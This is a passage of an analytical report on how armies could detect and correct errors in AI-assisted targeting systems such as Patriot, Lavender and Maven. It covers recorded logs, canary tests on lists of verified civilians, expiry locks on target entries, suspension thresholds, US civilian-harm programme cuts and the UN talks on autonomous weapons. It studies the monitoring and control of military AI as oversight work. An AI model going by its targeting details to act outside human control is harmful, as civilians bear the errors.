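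An army can also run a new program alongside its existing method for a few months, during which nobody acts on the program's proposals but staff investigate every disagreement between the two. Because the program processes real data, this would reveal some faults that appear only in use. It would not reveal errors that the program and the staff both make from a source they share, such as an outdated map.

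Army testers had seen the Patriot misclassify objects before 2003, which is good evidence that tests find faults. But finding the fault was not enough to save the Tornado's crew.

Recordings can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. A useful recording includes the sensor data, the software version, its output and confidence, what the operator's screen displayed and what the operator did. Israeli recordings revealed the clock error, while American commanders left their recorders off. If the US military had kept such records for its 2024 strikes in Iraq, it could have told Airwars whether software helped choose the target in the strike in which Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died.

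Secrecy is a bigger concern than storage, because an enemy could learn from a captured log what the sensors can detect. For drones that destroy themselves, the launching unit could at least keep a copy of the software version and the target settings. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks on autonomous weapons, reported that some participants wanted to restore earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability that was missing from the draft.

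Airports sometimes insert an artificial picture of a gun into an X-ray scan to see whether the screener notices. An army could test a program like Lavender in a similar way. Suppose the army keeps a list of 6,000 doctors, teachers and aid workers who are verified civilians, and has the program score them all every night. If the program normally flags two civilians in 1,000, it will flag about 12 people on the list. A fault that doubled the rate would raise the number to about 24, and staff would know the next morning, without needing a strike to reveal the fault.

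Testing Lavender on a list of verified civilians might have exposed its loose training labels if the list had included civil defence workers. But an army that regards those workers as Hamas operatives would leave them off. Civilians whom an army can verify may also differ from those it can't, and staff must keep the test cases strictly apart from real targets. There is no public evidence that any army has tried this kind of test with a targeting program.

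Some errors can be found only by checking what a strike actually hit. Staff should choose which strikes to verify at random before the attack, because if they choose afterward they will tend to pick the ones with clear video. The reviewers should be different people from those who chose the target, and should use sources outside the original file. This way of finding faults takes the most time and effort, since ground visits are often impossible and interviews take days. Checking Lavender's strikes this way would have shown whether the 10% error rate from October 2023 still held in December.

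Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is evidence against the idea that taking care must worsen military results, though it doesn't prove that checking targets wins battles, because better intelligence could explain both trends.

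Target entries that can go out of date need an expiry date. After that date, the software would not send the coordinates to a weapon until an analyst had attached a recent image and compared it with the original. A warning isn't enough, because the Iranian target data already included warnings and commanders reportedly bypassed them. Simply renewing the entry isn't enough either, since staff had reviewed the school's entry several times.

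If each check takes two hours, an analyst who works 1,800 hours a year can check 900 entries, so about 11 analysts could renew 10,000 entries every year. If the checks worked, a wrong entry would last a year at most, compared with about ten years at Minab. Expiry dates would cause the most difficulty at the start of a war, when commanders might find part of their list locked. Commanders could still override the lock for an urgent target if they signed for it by name. The evidence for expiry dates comes mainly from Minab, as no published trial has tested them.

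### Getting a correction to someone who can act

A link between two databases might have been enough to reveal the error at Minab sooner. When an analyst records that a building is now a school, software can attach the note to every target entry at that location and lock those entries until someone reviews them. Locking entries is safer than deleting them because analysts make mistakes and an enemy could try to use false reports to get a real arms depot off the list.

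Intelligence agencies keep some databases apart on purpose, so that one spy or hacker can't read everything. A link between them could preserve most of this protection by passing on only the coordinates and a mark that the entry is in dispute, without the source. Anyone with access to the target list would still learn that some agency had been looking at the building, but that seems a minor drawback.

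Every report also needs a named person who must answer it by a deadline. If that person misses the deadline, the report goes to a more senior officer. The Army had a similar system for the Patriot's equipment faults, but not for faults in training or procedures. Staff will spend time on many reports that turn out to be wrong.

People outside the armed forces need a way to report errors too. US law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to submit allegations of civilian casualties. But The Intercept reported that after the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars found that Southern Command had no procedure for receiving evidence from it. The Pentagon referred Airwars to its civilian-protection centre, which by then had only nine staff.

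### Stopping and repairing the system

An officer must be able to suspend a system before anyone fully understands the fault. This works best if the army has named that officer in advance, has a fallback ready, and lets the officer switch off one function while the rest keep running. After the loss of the Tornado in 2003, such an officer could have taken Patriot batteries out of automatic mode while keeping them in service. The Air Force's later ban on unapproved launches was riskier because it also covered launches against ballistic missiles.

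Nobody can suspend a drone that has no antenna, so its makers have to build limits into it. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asks states to restrict how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and how many attacks it can make. It also asks them to make sure the weapon can be switched off in time or will disable itself. These limits contain the damage from a fault that nobody has found yet. They work less well for cheap drones, because 1,000 drones that each attack once can repeat the same mistake 1,000 times.

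Commanders can also decide in advance what error rate would make them suspend a system. During a campaign they have strong reasons to accept whatever rate they find, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender. With a limit of 5%, the sample of several hundred names would have forced the army to either stop using the list or raise the limit in writing. Prosecutors could use a written limit as evidence, as they could a measured error rate. But a statistical test for a rising error rate can't start without a stated acceptable rate.

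A single event can also be the threshold. After the strike on the school, CENTCOM could have stopped attacking fixed targets whose imagery was old until analysts had rechecked them, while still attacking missile launchers. Iran might have used the pause to move equipment out of some buildings.

Finally, the office that writes a correction needs to know whether every unit has received it. Each system can report its software version to a central list, and until the update arrives, crews can confirm that they are following a temporary instruction. If the Patriot office's message of 21 February 1991 had told crews to restart every eight hours and report each restart, the office would have had four days to notice that Alpha Battery hadn't done so.

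Companies manage phones and laptops this way, so the method works on a large scale, but soldiers at the front have worse connections. A unit that transmits its software version may also give away its position. Drones in crates are harder still because somebody has to connect each one, but a unit could refuse to launch any drone whose software is older than a set date.

Security rules can delay repairs too. Kane and Chaudhry report that approval to run a program on a Pentagon network can take 12 to 18 months, although models change every few months. If a corrected version needs the same approval, the faulty one stays in use longer. They propose provisional security approvals for such models, but would still check separately whether a system does what its maker claims. This seems right, because rushing a security review carries different risks from rushing an accuracy test.

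### The US civilian-protection programme

The United States had begun to put some of these measures in place. In August 2022 the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, a list of 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon hired about 166 people for the work, according to Crootof.

The DoD Inspector General reports that by February 2025 the Army had completed three of five planned trial versions of a database for standardised reports of civilian harm. It had also revived a school for "red teams", independent staff who look for other explanations of the evidence, partly to prevent mistaken identifications. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, a red team might have asked whether the jugs held water rather than explosives. The Joint Special Operations Command had added training on cognitive bias to its mission preparation.

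Progress was slow even before the cuts. The Pentagon had mostly achieved seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly achieved the other four. Fourteen of its organisations reported trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee didn't assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out, and by September 2025 it had not met again.

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the civilian-protection centre. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision, but the Army had already stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and many of the staff had left. Officials told The Intercept that the few who remain may not investigate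 major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

The centre's unpublished annual report attributes the end of the database to a "Department-wide realignment of priorities and resources". *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) links the dismantling to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality".

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. The Joint Staff's vice director replied that the organisations involved were still meeting their legal duties, but gave the inspector general no new evidence. The policy chief said that reviews were under way and saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reported that Congressman Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are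 in violation of the law right now".

Software now does some of the work. The centre developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time to assess the civilian surroundings of an operation by 97% in an Army exercise. An official also credited a related tool, built on Maven, with giving civilians a "better layer of protection". The 97% figure measures speed, though. A slow assessment based on an old record cleared the school in Minab for attack, and a faster one based on the same record would have cleared it too.

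The full programme might have saved the school. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. The plan called for mapping where civilians are before an attack, which could have revealed the pupils. But the entry stayed wrong throughout the years when the programme was growing, and the database was for recording harm after strikes rather than correcting targets before them. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

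### The operational test office

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to make the cut. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In his memorandum, Hegseth justified the cut by saying that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

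This reason has some merit, because the armed services run their own tests and delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths. But a service that wants a weapon also has a motive to pass it in testing. The Army's own test team came under heavy pressure to support the Patriot's 2006 software despite simulated friendly-fire losses. An independent office can resist such pressure more easily, but only if it has enough staff to examine the system.

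The Pentagon has been adopting AI faster. Its January 2026 strategy requires it to take up leading models within 30 days of their release, and created a board that can waive testing rules not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry accept that some of the old barriers were overdue for removal. But Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, and by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadline for all three. They conclude that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its identifications in the war on Iran were correct.

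### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. It doesn't prescribe any particular test or expressly require the state to monitor the weapon in use. States don't have to publish their reviews either. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

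The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic tests, including against enemies who adapt. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. After a change to the software, testers must check that the safety features still work. The directive also provides for monitoring to detect when a change in a system's design or surroundings calls for new tests. This monitoring could help to catch distribution shift.

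The directive is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or make exceptions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also relies on the operational test office to judge whether the weapons under its oversight have met the testing standard, so cutting that office in half weakens the directive even if its text stays the same. A program like Maven probably falls outside most of these rules because it proposes targets and doesn't fire at them.

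### The United Nations talks

The UN experts have written a longer list of safeguards, but it isn't binding. Under their December 2025 draft, states "should" test autonomous weapons in realistic simulations, train the operators and take steps against automation bias. They should also legally review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies or selects targets, which would often include retraining a model. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, that the text should become a legally binding instrument.

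The experts changed the text again before adopting it on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair explained that he had removed one paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing, because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language while "should" risked weakening existing duties. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

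The chair says the final report still covers risk reduction throughout a weapon's life. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although it didn't fully reflect the progress made.

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the review conference in November. The conference asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, they have 2027 and 2028 to do so, and states will decide only afterward whether the result is binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one,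 but under the consensus rule a single objection can block it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would apply most clearly to one of the six cases, drones that select their own targets, and perhaps also to a Patriot battery in automatic mode. It would not cover Lavender or the database entry for the school in Minab, because people approved the attacks in both cases.
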